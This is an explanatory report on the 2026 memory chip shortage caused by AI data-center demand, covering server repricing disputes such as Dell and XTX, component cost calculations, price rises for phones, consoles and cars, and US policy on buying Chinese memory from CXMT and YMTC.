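Dell agreed to sell XTX Markets, a British trading firm, 1,680 servers with Nvidia GPUs for about $549 million. The servers were for a data center in Kajaani, Finland. XTX says it paid another $5 million to fix the price. Dell then asked for $62 to $70 million more, or 11 to 13% of the original price, according to 刘 (2026), in *最高45%！AI服务器签约后还要涨价，算力争夺战正在改写采购规则*. XTX's Finnish subsidiary sued Dell in Ireland. Dell refused to take a loss of tens of millions of dollars, according to The Irish Times' *Dell sued by Finnish company over $70m price increase*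 (2026).

XTX has put $70 million into escrow, where a third party holds it until the dispute is over, so that Dell can keep delivering. The Irish High Court scheduled the case for December and had not ruled by late November.

### What the contracts allow

Dell's standard US terms, dated November 13, 2026, allow it to raise the price of an accepted order, or cancel the order, at any time before shipment because of shortages, higher manufacturing costs, exchange rates or tariffs. Lenovo's terms allow it to change a price after confirming an order, and even after taking payment, if its costs change substantially.

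An older copy of Dell's *Commercial Terms of Sale* already allowed the company to change quoted prices because of shortages, and its terms for India contain almost the same clause.

Under both companies' current terms, a separate written agreement with the customer takes priority over the standard terms. Large buyers often negotiate one, so the standard terms do not determine whether Dell could charge XTX more, which depends on what XTX bought with its $5 million.

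It is also unclear whether the other trading firms' contracts allowed the increases. *Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro Are Hiking AI Server Prices* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the buyers did not confirm their terms to the Financial Times, that HPE and Supermicro declined to comment, and that Dell and Lenovo did not respond. One person familiar with the deals said that buyers now sign a contract with an "indicative price", which "could be arbitrarily high by the time they deliver it". A higher bill would not necessarily breach such a contract.

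HPE was the most open about its policy. IT Channel Oxygen reported that on February 5, 2026, HPE told its resellers, which handle many of its sales, that prices could change up to the day of shipment. HPE also cut how long its quotes stay valid from 30 days to 14. Some resellers warned that they might be unable to pass on an increase after a customer had placed an order, in which case they may have to absorb it themselves.

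HPE has since softened this policy. In June it went back to 30-day quotes for its resellers, and in August it promised not to change the price of confirmed orders worth less than $1 million. Its larger customers still bear the risk.

A buyer may not be free to delay or shrink an order. Some contracts allow deferrals within limits, and others treat any reduction as a breach, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

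### Why the trading firms paid

One buyer told the Financial Times that it had never walked away from a deal over a price increase. The headline of *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* (Ferreira, 2026) includes the phrase "the compute is valuable".

A firm that canceled its order would not have got the old price elsewhere, because other server makers faced the same memory costs, and it would probably have had to wait again. Suppose a GPU server earns a trading firm $20,000 a month after running costs. A $40,000 surcharge would take two months of earnings, while a six-month delay would cost the firm $120,000.

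Renting GPUs was also difficult. In the spring of 2026, customers had already booked all the rental capacity due to open before August or September, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Some were dividing up the computers they rented and subletting them.

HPE's chief executive, Antonio Neri, said in March that higher costs had had "zero impact on demand", according to CRN's *HPE CEO Antonio Neri*. That understates how much buyers care about price, because the company said the same day, in HPE's *Fiscal 2026 First Quarter Earnings Conference Call* (2026), that some customers had ordered early to avoid further increases. Those orders raise demand now and may reduce it later.

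### Why CPU servers rose more than GPU servers

The effect of memory prices on a server depends on how much of its cost was memory to begin with. If the price of everything else stays the same:

new cost ÷ old cost = 1 + memory's share × (memory price multiple − 1)

If memory makes up 30% of a server's cost and its price quadruples, the server costs 1.9 times as much. For every $100 of the original cost, memory rises from $30 to $120 and the other parts stay at $70, for a total of $190. The table shows the same calculation for other memory shares.

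| Memory's share before | Server cost if memory price × 4 | Server cost if memory price × 6 | Memory's share after × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.15 times | 1.25 times | 17% |
| 10% | 1.3 times | 1.5 times | 31% |
| 30% | 1.9 times | 2.5 times | 63% |
| 50% | 2.5 times | 3.5 times | 80% |
| 67% | 3.0 times | 4.3 times | 89% |

TrendForce's figures imply a roughly sixfold increase. 刘 reports that contract prices for server DRAM rose 64% in the second half of 2025, and that TrendForce expected them to rise by about another 270% in 2026. Together, these increases would bring prices to about 6.1 times their mid-2025 level (1.64 × 3.7). The consultancy Deloitte cites a similar forecast for 2026, a fourfold increase in the cost of DRAM for AI servers.

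JPMorgan expected DRAM prices at the end of 2026 to be just over five times their early 2024 level. Its figure is probably lower because it covers DRAM in general and starts from a different date.

In March, HPE's Neri said that DRAM and NAND made up more than half of the cost of materials in a traditional server. If memory prices had tripled since mid-2025, a 25% share then would have grown to 50% by March. If memory prices rose sixfold between mid-2025 and the end of 2026, the same server would cost 2.25 times as much. For its cost to triple, memory would have had to start at 40% of the total, so the report that some CPU servers tripled in price is plausible for those with a lot of memory. These estimates assume that DRAM and NAND prices rose at the same rate.

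The next table compares the costs of two servers in dollars, using the contract prices of the 16-gigabit DDR5 chip in October 2025 and September 2026. The cost of the other parts is an assumption, and the table excludes the chips for error correction.

| | CPU server | GPU server |
|---|---|---|
| DDR5 memory | 1.5 terabytes (768 chips) | 2 terabytes (1,024 chips) |
| Memory cost, October 2025 | $6,700 | $8,900 |
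| Memory cost, September 2026 | $36,900 | $49,200 |
| Other parts | $9,000 | $300,000 |
| Total, October 2025 | $15,700 | $308,900 |
| Total, September 2026 | $45,900 | $349,200 |
| Increase | 192% | 13% |

The GPU server contains more DDR5 than the CPU server, and its price rises by more dollars, but the increase is small compared with the cost of its GPUs.

Dell wanted another $37,000 to $42,000 for each of XTX's servers, which cost about $327,000 each. The DDR5 in the example accounts for an increase of about $40,000. XTX's servers may contain a different amount of memory, and Dell made its demand by June, before DDR5 reached its September price. Even so, higher component costs would roughly explain the amount Dell demanded.

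GPUs also contain HBM, whose cost Nvidia includes in its own prices. Nvidia's gross margin is 75%, according to ThePrint, so a product that it sells for $40,000 costs about $10,000 to make. If HBM made up half of that cost and its price doubled, Nvidia could cover the increase by charging $5,000, or 12.5%, more. Bloomberg reported in August that Nvidia planned to raise the prices of its AI servers by more than 15%, Faisal notes.

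If $250,000 of the GPU server's other parts came from Nvidia and their price rose by 15%, the server's total increase would be 25%, within the 20 to 30% that the Financial Times' source estimated.

A 45% price increase after signing is easier to explain for a CPU server than for a GPU server. If memory made up half of a CPU server's cost at signing, memory prices would have needed to rise only 90% before delivery. If DDR5 made up 10% of a GPU server's cost and nothing else changed, the price of DDR5 would have had to rise to 5.5 times its level at signing. DDR5 did rise that much between October 2025 and September 2026, but few buyers would have waited exactly those eleven months for delivery.

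Server makers can also add some profit of their own. HPE said it was protecting its margins, and its server and storage segment's operating profit rose 18% over the year while revenue fell 3%. The segment's operating margin was 10.2%, far below the 72 to 80% that the largest memory makers earned later in the year. HPE also steered customers toward servers with less memory, which cost less but may be slower.

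### Server SSDs

NAND revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was around 400% higher than a year earlier, according to Choi. Like the 369% for DRAM, this figure measures revenue rather than price. Makers shipped 14% more bits, so the average price per bit rose roughly 340%. Part of that increase came from a shift toward expensive enterprise SSDs.

Server SSD prices began rising in the autumn of 2025, when Samsung raised its prices by up to 35%, Tom's Hardware reported. Prices were still rising quickly a year later. In the third quarter of 2026, Kioxia's average price rose by around 25% and its bit shipments by a little over 10%, raising its revenue by 40%. Micron's average NAND price rose about 30% from June to August. SanDisk's share of the market rose one percentage point measured in bits but fell two points measured in revenue, because it sold fewer of the expensive drives than its rivals.

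AI is the main cause of the SSD shortage, since companies use SSDs to store training data and to hold parts of conversations that do not fit in DRAM. A shortage of hard disks also increased demand for SSDs. In September 2025, TrendForce reported that delivery times for the large hard disks used in data centers had grown from weeks to more than a year, which gave cloud companies a reason to buy SSDs instead. Manufacturers had also cut production of NAND, the memory chips in SSDs, in 2023 and again in early 2025 because demand was weak, so they had little spare output when orders rose.

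SSDs may become easier to buy sooner than DRAM. TrendForce forecast in late September that NAND contract prices would rise 15 to 20% in the fourth quarter, more than conventional DRAM prices. But by November the price of basic NAND was falling and Chinese cloud companies were cutting their SSD orders. A buyer that signs a fixed-price contract for SSDs now could therefore overpay.

### Server CPUs

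In February 2026, Intel and AMD told Chinese customers that server CPUs were in short supply, according to RTÉ's *Intel, AMD notify customers in China of lengthy waits for CPUs*. Intel warned of waits of up to six months. Prices for its server products in China had generally risen by more than 10%, though the increase varied by contract.

AI caused part of this shortage. AI agents add to demand for CPUs, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes both AMD's CPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. Intel's manufacturing problems were a separate cause. Intel makes most of its server CPUs in its own factories, and its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in January that yields (the share of chips that work) were still below what he wanted.

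A 10% increase in CPU prices adds little to a server's cost compared with the increase in memory prices. If the two CPUs in the example server account for $6,000 of the $9,000 spent on other parts, they would add $600, while the DDR5 adds about $30,000. The six-month wait for CPUs is more serious, since a server cannot run without them.

A late CPU can also make the memory more expensive. Suppose a customer orders a server in which memory is half the cost, and the server maker waits six months for the CPU. If memory prices rise 30% in that time and the contract allows repricing, the customer pays 15% more for the server. Server makers could avoid this by buying the memory early, but they would need more cash to hold it.

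By September, TrendForce expected CPU supply to grow faster than memory supply, so memory was probably holding back more servers than CPUs were, at least outside China. The analyst Jack Gold said in August that memory shortages had delayed and reduced shipments of AI racks, according to Techstrong IT.

### Circuit boards, glass cloth and copper laminate

Server makers also blamed their price increases on a worldwide shortage of circuit boards that forecasters expect to last until 2028, according to Kommersant. A circuit board connects a server's chips and holds them in place. Manufacturers make it from copper-clad laminate, which is glass cloth soaked in resin with a thin copper sheet on one or both sides. They etch the copper into wires and press many layers together.

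AI servers need boards with more layers, so each board takes more laminate. They also need special kinds of glass, because fast signals weaken in ordinary board material and large chip packages can warp when they heat up. Nittobo, a Japanese company, makes most of the glass cloth that expands very little with heat, and a rival would need time to match its quality. Nittobo raised its glass fiber prices by 20% from August 2025. Resonac, a Japanese laminate maker, announced price increases of at least 30% from March 2026.

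Demand from AI explains the shortage of special glass better than it explains the price of copper. Copper passed $13,000 a metric ton for the first time in January 2026, partly because of a mudslide at the Grasberg mine in Indonesia and fears of American tariffs. The higher price raises the cost of every circuit board, including those in washing machines.

Even a large increase in board prices adds little to the cost of a server. If boards make up 3% of that cost, a 30% increase in their price adds 0.9%. A missing board can still delay a delivery for weeks, but that does not justify a 45% price increase.

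The table separates the effects of AI demand from other causes.

| Part | How AI contributes | Other causes | Reported price change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server DRAM | Memory for AI servers and agents; production moved to HBM | Low investment after the 2023 slump | About 6 times by end of 2026, from mid-2025 (partly forecast) |
| Server SSDs | Training data and model memory | Earlier production cuts; few hard disks | NAND average about 4.4 times in a year |
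| Server CPUs | AI agents; competition for TSMC's capacity | Intel's manufacturing problems | Over 10% for Intel in China, February 2026 |
| Circuit boards | More layers and special glass | Copper prices | 20% for Nittobo's glass fiber, at least 30% for Resonac's laminate |

Memory is therefore both the part with the largest price increase and the one whose shortage owes the most to AI.

### Who can still afford computing power

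CSIS argues that the shortage will widen the gap between the largest technology companies and everyone else. It says higher prices are "not a binding constraint" for hyperscalers, while smaller companies, universities and governments will pay more and get less computing power. CSIS bases this on reasoning and gives no figures for what universities or governments have bought.

Hyperscalers buy much of their memory directly from the makers, often under long-term agreements, and design many of their own servers, so Dell's standard terms rarely affect them. Despite these advantages, they cannot avoid the shortage altogether. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta are developing their own AI chips to depend less on Nvidia, but those chips also need memory from Samsung, SK hynix and Micron (Fortune, 2026).

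A university with a fixed budget has to buy fewer machines. At the prices in the example, $1 million would have bought 63 CPU servers in October 2025 and 21 in September 2026. For GPU servers, $10 million would have bought 32 then and would buy 25 now, counting Nvidia's price increase. The loss is much greater for research that runs on CPUs and needs a lot of memory, such as some work in genetics, than for AI research. CSIS's argument about access to AI does not account for this difference.

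Price increases after signing also cause more trouble for public buyers than for trading firms, which can approve an extra 25% in an afternoon if they expect to earn it back. A university or government agency may need a new grant or a new round of bids, and prices may rise again while it waits.

Smaller cloud companies, often called neoclouds, borrow money to buy GPU servers and rent them to AI developers, sometimes at rents fixed for years. Suppose a neocloud buys the example GPU server for $309,000 and expects to collect $440,000 in rent after running costs, leaving a profit of $131,000 before interest. If the server maker adds $40,000 to the price before delivery, that profit falls by about 31%, although the server's price has risen only 13%. The lender may also have agreed to a loan based on the old price.

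Cloud companies pass the higher cost of memory on to their customers where contracts allow it. Many have raised prices for AI developers, according to Liu's *Why GPU Server Prices Are Unpredictable*. Start-ups that rent their computers can therefore end up paying for the rise in memory prices too.

Payment terms favor large companies too. Lenovo's chief financial officer, Winston Cheng, told 刘 that Lenovo extends credit to big internet companies but asks some neoclouds to pay in advance. Some customers that used to ask for 30 days to pay now offer the full price up front to secure servers, which a start-up with good technology but little cash cannot do.

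New customers also join a long queue. Dell sold $16.4 billion of AI servers in its second fiscal quarter and ended the quarter with $95 billion of unfilled AI server orders. At that rate, it would take almost a year and a half to fill them, though Dell will probably deliver faster as it gets more parts.

Some governments are better placed than others to get servers. HPE had a record $5 billion of unfilled AI orders in March, mostly from businesses and from governments building their own AI systems. Those governments had the money to place large orders, but a city council or a public university may not. Smaller public buyers gain more from HPE's August promise on orders under $1 million, which would protect a university department that spends $900,000 on servers.

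## What the shortage does to consumer electronics

Makers of phones, laptops and consoles get lower priority than cloud companies for memory chips, and their customers are paying higher prices as a result. The Wall Street Journal's *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* (2026), published the week of Thanksgiving, described companies scrambling for chips while electronics prices soared ahead of the holidays.

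Purism resorted to eBay for memory chips and bought as few as five there, according to *Memory Chip Shortage Pushes Purism to Buy as Few as Five Chips* (Pritchard, 2026). Five chips are enough for five phones if each phone needs one memory package. Purism's Liberty Phone sells for about $2,000, so the company can afford an expensive chip if it can find one that fits. Chips from unfamiliar sellers may be fake. Small phone and laptop makers now have to test for counterfeits and are redesigning their products, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI-induced memory shortage is changing how devices are built*.

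Framework, an American maker of repairable laptops, stopped selling separate RAM sticks in November 2025. It then raised the price of at least one of its computers every month through February 2026, according to Ars Technica's *DIY PC maker Framework has needed monthly price hikes* (2026). It raised some DDR5 prices again in November 2026, Pritchard reports. Apple, which buys far more memory than Framework, kept its increases small until June, when it raised its prices too.

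### What the memory in a device costs

The table compares the cost of DRAM in four example devices. The phone costs are based on an average price for all DRAM of $0.45 per gigabit in the third quarter of 2025 and $1.90 in the same quarter of 2026. The laptop costs are based on the contract price of the 16-gigabit DDR5 chip in October 2025 and September 2026.

| Device and its 2025 price | DRAM | Cost in 2025 | Cost in 2026 | Increase as a share of the 2025 price |
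|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget phone, $120 | 4 GB | $14 | $61 | 39% |
| Premium phone, $1,000 | 12 GB | $43 | $182 | 14% |
| Basic laptop, $700 | 16 GB | $70 | $384 | 45% |
| Premium laptop, $1,500 | 16 GB | $70 | $384 | 21% |

The premium phone has three times as much memory as the budget phone but sells for more than eight times as much, so the same rise in memory prices is a much smaller share of its price. Flash storage has also become more expensive. If the budget phone's flash cost $5 in 2025 and rose as much as the average for NAND, it would now cost $22. DRAM and flash together would cost $83, in a phone that used to sell for $120.

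The laptop rows probably overstate what the largest makers pay. At the average DRAM price, 16 gigabytes would have gone up by $186 instead of $314. Apple raised the starting prices of its MacBooks and iPads by $200, according to Consumer Reports' *Why Are Prices for Cars and Tech Suddenly Spiking?*

Estimates of memory's share of a device's cost vary widely. CSIS puts DRAM at up to 30% of input costs for phones and laptops. Carl Pei, chief executive of the phone maker Nothing, said in June that memory had become the most expensive part of a smartphone (Hector (2026), in *If you've been waiting to upgrade a device*). Tom's Hardware reports that Fairphone, a small Dutch maker of repairable phones, puts memory at 60% of its materials cost. That figure may include flash, and a small buyer pays more for its chips. It is plausible either way, because memory's share would reach 60% if it started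 at a quarter of the materials cost and its price rose to 4.5 times the old level.

### How device makers respond

Most makers have raised prices. On August 1, 2026, Microsoft raised the price of Xbox consoles by $100 for those with 512 gigabytes of storage and $150 for those with a terabyte, Burke and colleagues report. The Xbox Series X now costs $800, up from $650. It cost $500 when it came out in 2020, and consoles normally get cheaper as they age.

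Microsoft reported that its memory and storage costs had risen 2.5-fold. If these parts used to cost $100 per console, they now cost $250, and the $150 price increase just covers the difference. Microsoft also said it expected the costs to double again by the fall of 2027, which would add another $250 under the same assumption.

Sony added $100 to $150 to the price of the PlayStation 5, and Nintendo raised the price of the Switch 2, according to Consumer Reports. Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, said in June that the company had been trying to protect its customers but that "the situation has become unsustainable". Amazon said in August that it had absorbed the higher costs for as long as it could (Hawkins (2026), in *Amazon Devices Just Got A Lot More Expensive*). It raised the price of its Echo Dot speaker from $50 to $80. In October, a single 8-gigabit DDR4 chip cost $27.50, more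 than half the speaker's old price.

A maker can instead fit less memory. At September's contract price, putting 8 gigabytes in a laptop rather than 16 saves $192, but the laptop slows down sooner with many programs open, and in many thin laptops the owner cannot add more memory later. Phone makers have also been fitting less memory, according to Counterpoint findings from November 25 in Prokerala's *Global smartphone shipments projected to fall 14 pc in 2026* (2026).

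Others use recycled chips or older types of memory. In June, Commodore cut the price of its Callback 8020 flip phone by $100, to $399, by fitting recycled memory chips as standard and no longer including earphones. Buyers can pay extra for new chips (James (2026), in *Commodore drops Callback flip phone by $100*). That month AMD also brought back a three-year-old gaming processor, largely because it works with the older DDR4 memory, according to Consumer Reports. This helps people who already own DDR4 more than those who have to buy it, since DDR4 now costs about as much per gigabit as DDR5. Acer, HP and Asus have reportedly put small amounts of CXMT memory in some laptops sold only in Asia (Barr (2026), in *The RAM Crisis Is Forcing PC Makers to Team Up*).

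Makers drop a model when they can neither raise its price far enough nor cut its memory any further. Android phone companies that specialize in cheap phones have been withdrawing their cheapest models, and shipments in that segment fell almost 60% over the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to IDC (2026). Microsoft dropped an expensive model, the 2-terabyte Xbox, whose storage cost the most.

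Valve, which runs the PC game store Steam, delayed the launch of its Steam Machine, a small gaming computer. In February 2026 it said that memory and storage shortages had forced it to reconsider the computer's price and shipping date.

The best-known delay, Apple's move of the standard iPhone 18 from late 2026 to early 2027, is harder to blame on the memory shortage. In Evertiq's *Will there be no tech under the Christmas tree this year?* (2026), Marco Mezger, an executive at the memory distributor Neumonda, presents the delay as a result of the shortage. But IDC had already built the new date into its forecast in late 2025 and listed it as a change in Apple's product cycle, separately from the shortage (TelecomLead's *Global smartphone shipments to decline 0.9% in 2026*). IDC's explanation is more convincing because Apple had made the decision before most of the price rise.

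### Samsung's loss on phones

A maker can also keep selling and lose money, as Samsung's mobile and network business did in the third quarter of 2026. Even so, Samsung and Apple were the only large phone makers to gain market share that quarter (Rojas, 2026, *Memory chip costs drive smartphone shipments to 14-year low*).

A year earlier the same business had made an operating profit of 3.6 trillion won, or about $2.7 billion at the 2026 exchange rate. Samsung shipped roughly 60 million phones in that quarter, so it earned about $45 per phone, ignoring the small contribution from network equipment. The price of the DRAM in the example budget phone has since risen by $46. An increase of that size could wipe out the profit unless Samsung charged more, and many of its phones have two or three times as much memory.

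Samsung makes much of its own memory, so a large part of what its phone business pays for chips becomes revenue for its chip division. Fairphone and Nothing face similar price increases, but their money goes to outside suppliers.

### How many phones and PCs were sold

IDC has revised its forecast for smartphone shipments in 2026 four times.

| Date of forecast | Shipments in 2026 | Shipments in 2027 | Average price in 2026 |
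|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | −0.9% | | |
| February 2026 | −12.9% | +2% | |
| May 2026 | −13.9% | −1.1% | $550 |
| August 2026 | −16.7% | | $581 |
| December 2026 | −14% | −12.6% | about $585 (implied) |

The first forecast comes from TelecomLead. The February forecast comes from BizTechReports' *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13% in 2026* (2026) and Popal and Jeronimo (2026). For May, the 2026 shipments come from Hetzscholdt's *Demand destruction is now measurable* (2026) and the other figures from IT Brief. In August, Popal, Jeronimo and Reith expected the average price to rise 27.6% (*Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*, 2026). The December figures come from Gangwar's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (2026). Gangwar also reports that IDC expects an average price of $682 in 2027, with makers raising prices by 10 to 30%.

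The December forecast predicts a smaller fall in 2026 than August's did, but a far worse 2027 than May's did. Both changes may be partly due to people buying phones early to avoid the next price increase, which moves sales from 2027 into 2026. Counterpoint's forecast for 2026, a fall of 13.9%, is close to IDC's, but it expects a fall of only 6% in 2027.

Global smartphone shipments fell 22% from a year earlier to 255.3 million in the third quarter of 2026, the largest drop on record, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). That is about 72 million fewer phones. Counterpoint estimated a 20% fall, to the lowest third-quarter level since 2012.

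PC shipments also fell by about 20% in the third quarter, TechRadar reports. TrendForce estimates a 14% fall in notebook shipments in the third quarter and a further 9% in the fourth, according to 24/7 Wall St. These figures appear to compare each quarter with the one before, which would leave fourth-quarter notebook shipments 22% below the second quarter's, even though laptop makers usually ship more for the holidays. IDC expects PC shipments to fall by a double-digit percentage in 2027 as well.

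The American electronics chain Best Buy reported that customers seemed undeterred by higher prices and were still buying laptops and other things they needed, according to CSIS. Its customers live in a rich country, and some may have bought early. Shipments can also fall before retail sales do, because they count what makers send to shops and distributors.

Shops usually report holiday sales in dollars, so their totals, like the 369% rise in DRAM revenue, reflect prices as well as the number of items sold. If shops sell 15% fewer phones at an average price 27.6% higher, their phone revenue grows by 8%. IDC's figures imply that buyers will spend about 11% more on 14% fewer phones over the whole of 2026. Black Friday discounts can also mislead, because they may apply to prices that have recently risen. An $800 Xbox at 20% off costs $640, only $10 less than its full price before August.

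### Why cheap phones suffer most

Makers shipped 533 million phones priced under $200 in 2025, and IDC expects about 180 million in 2027, according to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026). Total phone shipments would fall from about 1.27 billion to 953 million over the same two years. Subtracting the phones under $200 leaves 735 million in 2025 and 773 million in 2027, so shipments of phones at $200 or more would rise.

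Some of those phones have only changed category, because a $180 phone that now costs $230 no longer counts as cheap, but others have disappeared from the market. In February, Popal and Jeronimo already called phones under $100, a segment of 171 million devices, "permanently uneconomical", because they did not expect memory prices to return to their old level. Makers of cheap phones already had very thin margins. The example budget phone would have to sell for about $166 just to cover its more expensive DRAM, and many people who could pay $120 cannot pay $166.

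The disappearance of cheap phones also raises the average price, even if no individual phone costs more. IDC's August forecast implies an average of $455 in 2025. If phones under $200 averaged $130 that year, the rest must have averaged about $690. If both prices stayed the same until 2027 and only the numbers sold changed, the overall average would still rise to about $585, more than half of the way to IDC's forecast of $682. This overstates the effect, because a phone that has just crossed the $200 line costs far less than $690. Even so, a 50% rise in the average since 2025 does not mean that someone replacing a phone with a similar model will pay 50% more.

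Official inflation figures are meant to track the prices of similar products, so they avoid most of this problem. In India, inflation in information and communication equipment rose from 4.94% in September 2026 to 7.75% in October, and the finance ministry linked the increase to the AI-driven chip shortage (Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Driven Chip Shortage Pushes Up Consumer Electronics Prices in India* (2026)). That is a sharp jump for one month, but 7.75% is still much smaller than the 27.6% rise in the average phone price worldwide.

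People in poorer countries are the most likely to go without a phone. In February, IDC expected phone shipments to fall 12.9% worldwide, 20.6% in the Middle East and Africa, and 10.5% in China. By August, it expected a drop of over 20% across emerging markets. IDC notes that buyers in the United States and Britain can more often spread the cost of an expensive phone over a long interest-free loan.

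In *RAMaggedon* (2026), Dion Price, chief executive of the software company Trustonic, calls the result a crisis of digital inclusion. His company sells software that locks a phone when its owner falls behind on payments, so it gains if more people buy on credit. His concern is still reasonable, because in many countries a cheap phone is people's only way to get online, receive wages or send money.

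Phone shipments can fall without people losing access to phones. A family that replaces its phones every four years instead of every three buys 25% fewer a year and still has them all. Some people may also buy second-hand phones instead of new ones. First-time buyers have no old phone to keep, and they must compete for used ones with people who would previously have bought new.

### Cars

A new car contains $100 to $300 worth of memory, up from $50 to $100 five years ago, according to Edward Wilford of the research firm Omdia, quoted in Consumer Reports. Part of the increase comes from more screens and driver-assistance systems. Even $300 is only 0.6% of the price of a $50,000 car.

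Wilford also estimates that the broader increase, including other components and suppliers' markups, can reach $2,000 to $3,000 per car before tariffs. Memory accounts for at most $250 of this, or about a tenth. AI data centers, which the article's headline blames for the price of both cars and tech, explain laptop prices much better than car prices. Patrick Manzi, chief economist of the National Automobile Dealers Association, believes electronics are adding to car prices but has no exact numbers. He says the average price buyers pay for a new car is slightly below its 2022 peak after adjusting for inflation.

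Carmakers have the same choices as phone makers. Some have raised the mandatory delivery charge, which increases what buyers pay without changing the advertised price. Carmakers can easily afford higher chip prices, but running out of chips is a bigger threat to them because they cannot quickly approve a replacement. In 2021, shortages of other kinds of chips stopped production lines around the world.

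### Tariffs and other costs

Console prices started rising before memory became expensive. Sony raised the price of the PlayStation 5 by $50 to $550 in August 2025, after increases by Microsoft and Nintendo, according to Fortune (2025). Best Buy had said in May 2025 that tariffs were making it raise prices. A 16-gigabit DDR5 chip cost only $8.70 two months after Sony's increase, so memory prices can explain little of that increase.

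The later price increases fit rising memory costs better than they fit tariffs. Microsoft raised Xbox prices worldwide in August 2026, and American tariffs do not apply to consoles sold in Germany or Japan, or to phones sold in India. The $650 American price of a PlayStation 5 includes a $50 increase from 2025 and a $100 increase from 2026, so about a third of the rise came before the memory boom.

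This method separates the causes only by date, so it cannot show how much of a 2026 price increase in the United States covers tariffs that companies had previously absorbed. The war between the United States and Iran also raised oil and transport prices in 2026, and IT Brief reports that IDC counted the war as a second pressure on phone makers, behind the memory shortage. Microsoft gives a figure for its memory costs, but most companies mention only "component costs" without saying how much of them is memory.

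### The industry associations' letter

In 2026 nine American industry associations representing makers of consumer electronics and other products wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. They warned of an "urgent imbalance in the market for memory chips" that could bring lasting price increases for households, more expensive internet equipment, and disruption to the production of cars and medical devices. CSIS lists their five requests:

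- more memory production in the United States and allied countries
- trade deals that make supply chains more resilient
- a share of existing output for companies that serve consumers
- a review of funding under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories, to find ways of easing the shortage
- action on regulations that limit global supply

Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio also wrote to Lutnick, mainly about the car industry. He wanted the administration to press Micron, SK hynix and Samsung to put American demand for memory first.

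Samsung, SK hynix and Micron replied that government action on prices or production could "distort" the market and worsen the shortage. They also opposed letting in Chinese competitors. All three benefit from the present market, so their position is unsurprising, but they have a point about price controls. If the government capped the price of a laptop chip at $20 while cloud companies could pay $48 for the same kind of memory, the makers would sell even less to laptop companies.

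The request for a share of existing output is the only one of the five that could clearly help within months, because new factories take years and Micron makes less than 2% of its memory in the United States. But each chip reserved for a phone would be taken from another buyer, probably a data center, and the government would have to decide what happens to long-term agreements that already promise the chip to a cloud company.

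The request about regulations could also work quickly if it covers the rules that discourage American companies from buying Chinese memory. Apple has publicly argued for limited use of those chips, while the three makers want to keep them out.

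## Whether US companies should buy Chinese memory

An American laptop maker that cannot get enough DRAM from Samsung, SK hynix or Micron has one other large supplier to try, CXMT in Hefei, China. The Pentagon links CXMT to China's military, so Apple is in a dispute with Micron and members of Congress over buying from the company.

Lauryn Williams, who wrote the July CSIS analysis of the shortage, published a second paper on November 19. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (Williams, 2026) describes how American companies that want conventional DRAM must weigh their short-term needs against longer-term considerations. In July, CSIS had reported that experts wanted much more analysis of the costs and benefits before anyone decided whether US companies should buy Chinese memory.

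### What CXMT and YMTC can make

CXMT makes DDR4, DDR5 and LPDDR5X. It has displayed LPDDR5X chips rated at 10,667 megabits per second, about as fast as that type of memory gets (Zuhair, in *The U.S. Moves Once Again to Ban Chinese Memory*). A phone maker would therefore give up little speed by using them.

CXMT is weaker in manufacturing. *Should the US Buy from CXMT?*, an essay in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, puts its process at least three generations behind those of the big three. That makes each bit more expensive to produce. Export controls keep CXMT from buying the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, which cost about $400 million each. ChinaTalk does not expect China to have its own before 2030.

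TechSpot's *Chinese memory maker CXMT's output has grown from 40,000 to 720,000 wafers* (2026) gives no time period in its headline. The 720,000 figure is much more likely to be quarterly, or 240,000 wafers a month, than monthly. If OpenAI's target of 900,000 wafers a month equaled about 40% of the world's DRAM capacity, 720,000 a month would be almost a third of it, far too much for a company with about a tenth of the market.

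CXMT also wants to make HBM. ChinaTalk expected it to devote about 20% of its growing capacity in 2026 to HBM3, which is two generations behind its rivals, and cited estimates that fewer than 40% of the stacks would work before the end of the year. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by November 25. Huawei ships its own HBM, but nobody has named the supplier.

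YMTC makes NAND flash for phones and SSDs. In April it announced two factories in addition to one already under construction, and it expects to more than double its capacity by 2027, according to *China is poised to gain as global memory makers pivot* by MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China. YMTC has faced tighter American export restrictions than CXMT since 2022 and has expanded by relying more on Chinese suppliers.

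### What US law forbids

No American law bans an ordinary company from buying standard memory chips from CXMT or YMTC. The rules most often described as bans restrict what the government buys or what American companies sell to the two firms.

| Measure | What it restricts | CXMT | YMTC | Does it stop Apple from using the chips in a phone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's Section 1260H list | Nothing directly; it names companies linked to China's military | Listed | Listed | No |
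| Section 805 of the 2024 defense act | Pentagon contracts with companies on the 1260H list | Covered | Covered | No |
| Commerce Department's Entity List | Exports to the listed company | Not listed as of August 2026 | Listed since 2022 | No |
| Section 5949 of the 2023 defense act | Federal purchases of products that contain the chips, from December 23, 2027 | Covered | Covered | No, but federal agencies could not buy the phone |

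The Pentagon uses the 1260H list to warn private companies about the risks, including to their reputation, of working with firms tied to China's military (Sobolik, in *Trump Administration Strikes Big Blow*). The list affects government contracts only through other laws, such as Section 805. The Pentagon first listed CXMT in January 2025. In February 2026 it published a notice removing the company and withdrew the notice the same day, then listed CXMT again in June, according to *CXMT's lawsuit pushes back against groundless US tech bullying* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. CSIS also describes the brief removal, which included YMTC, and says nobody explained it. The list grew from 134 companies to 188 between January 2025 and June 2026.

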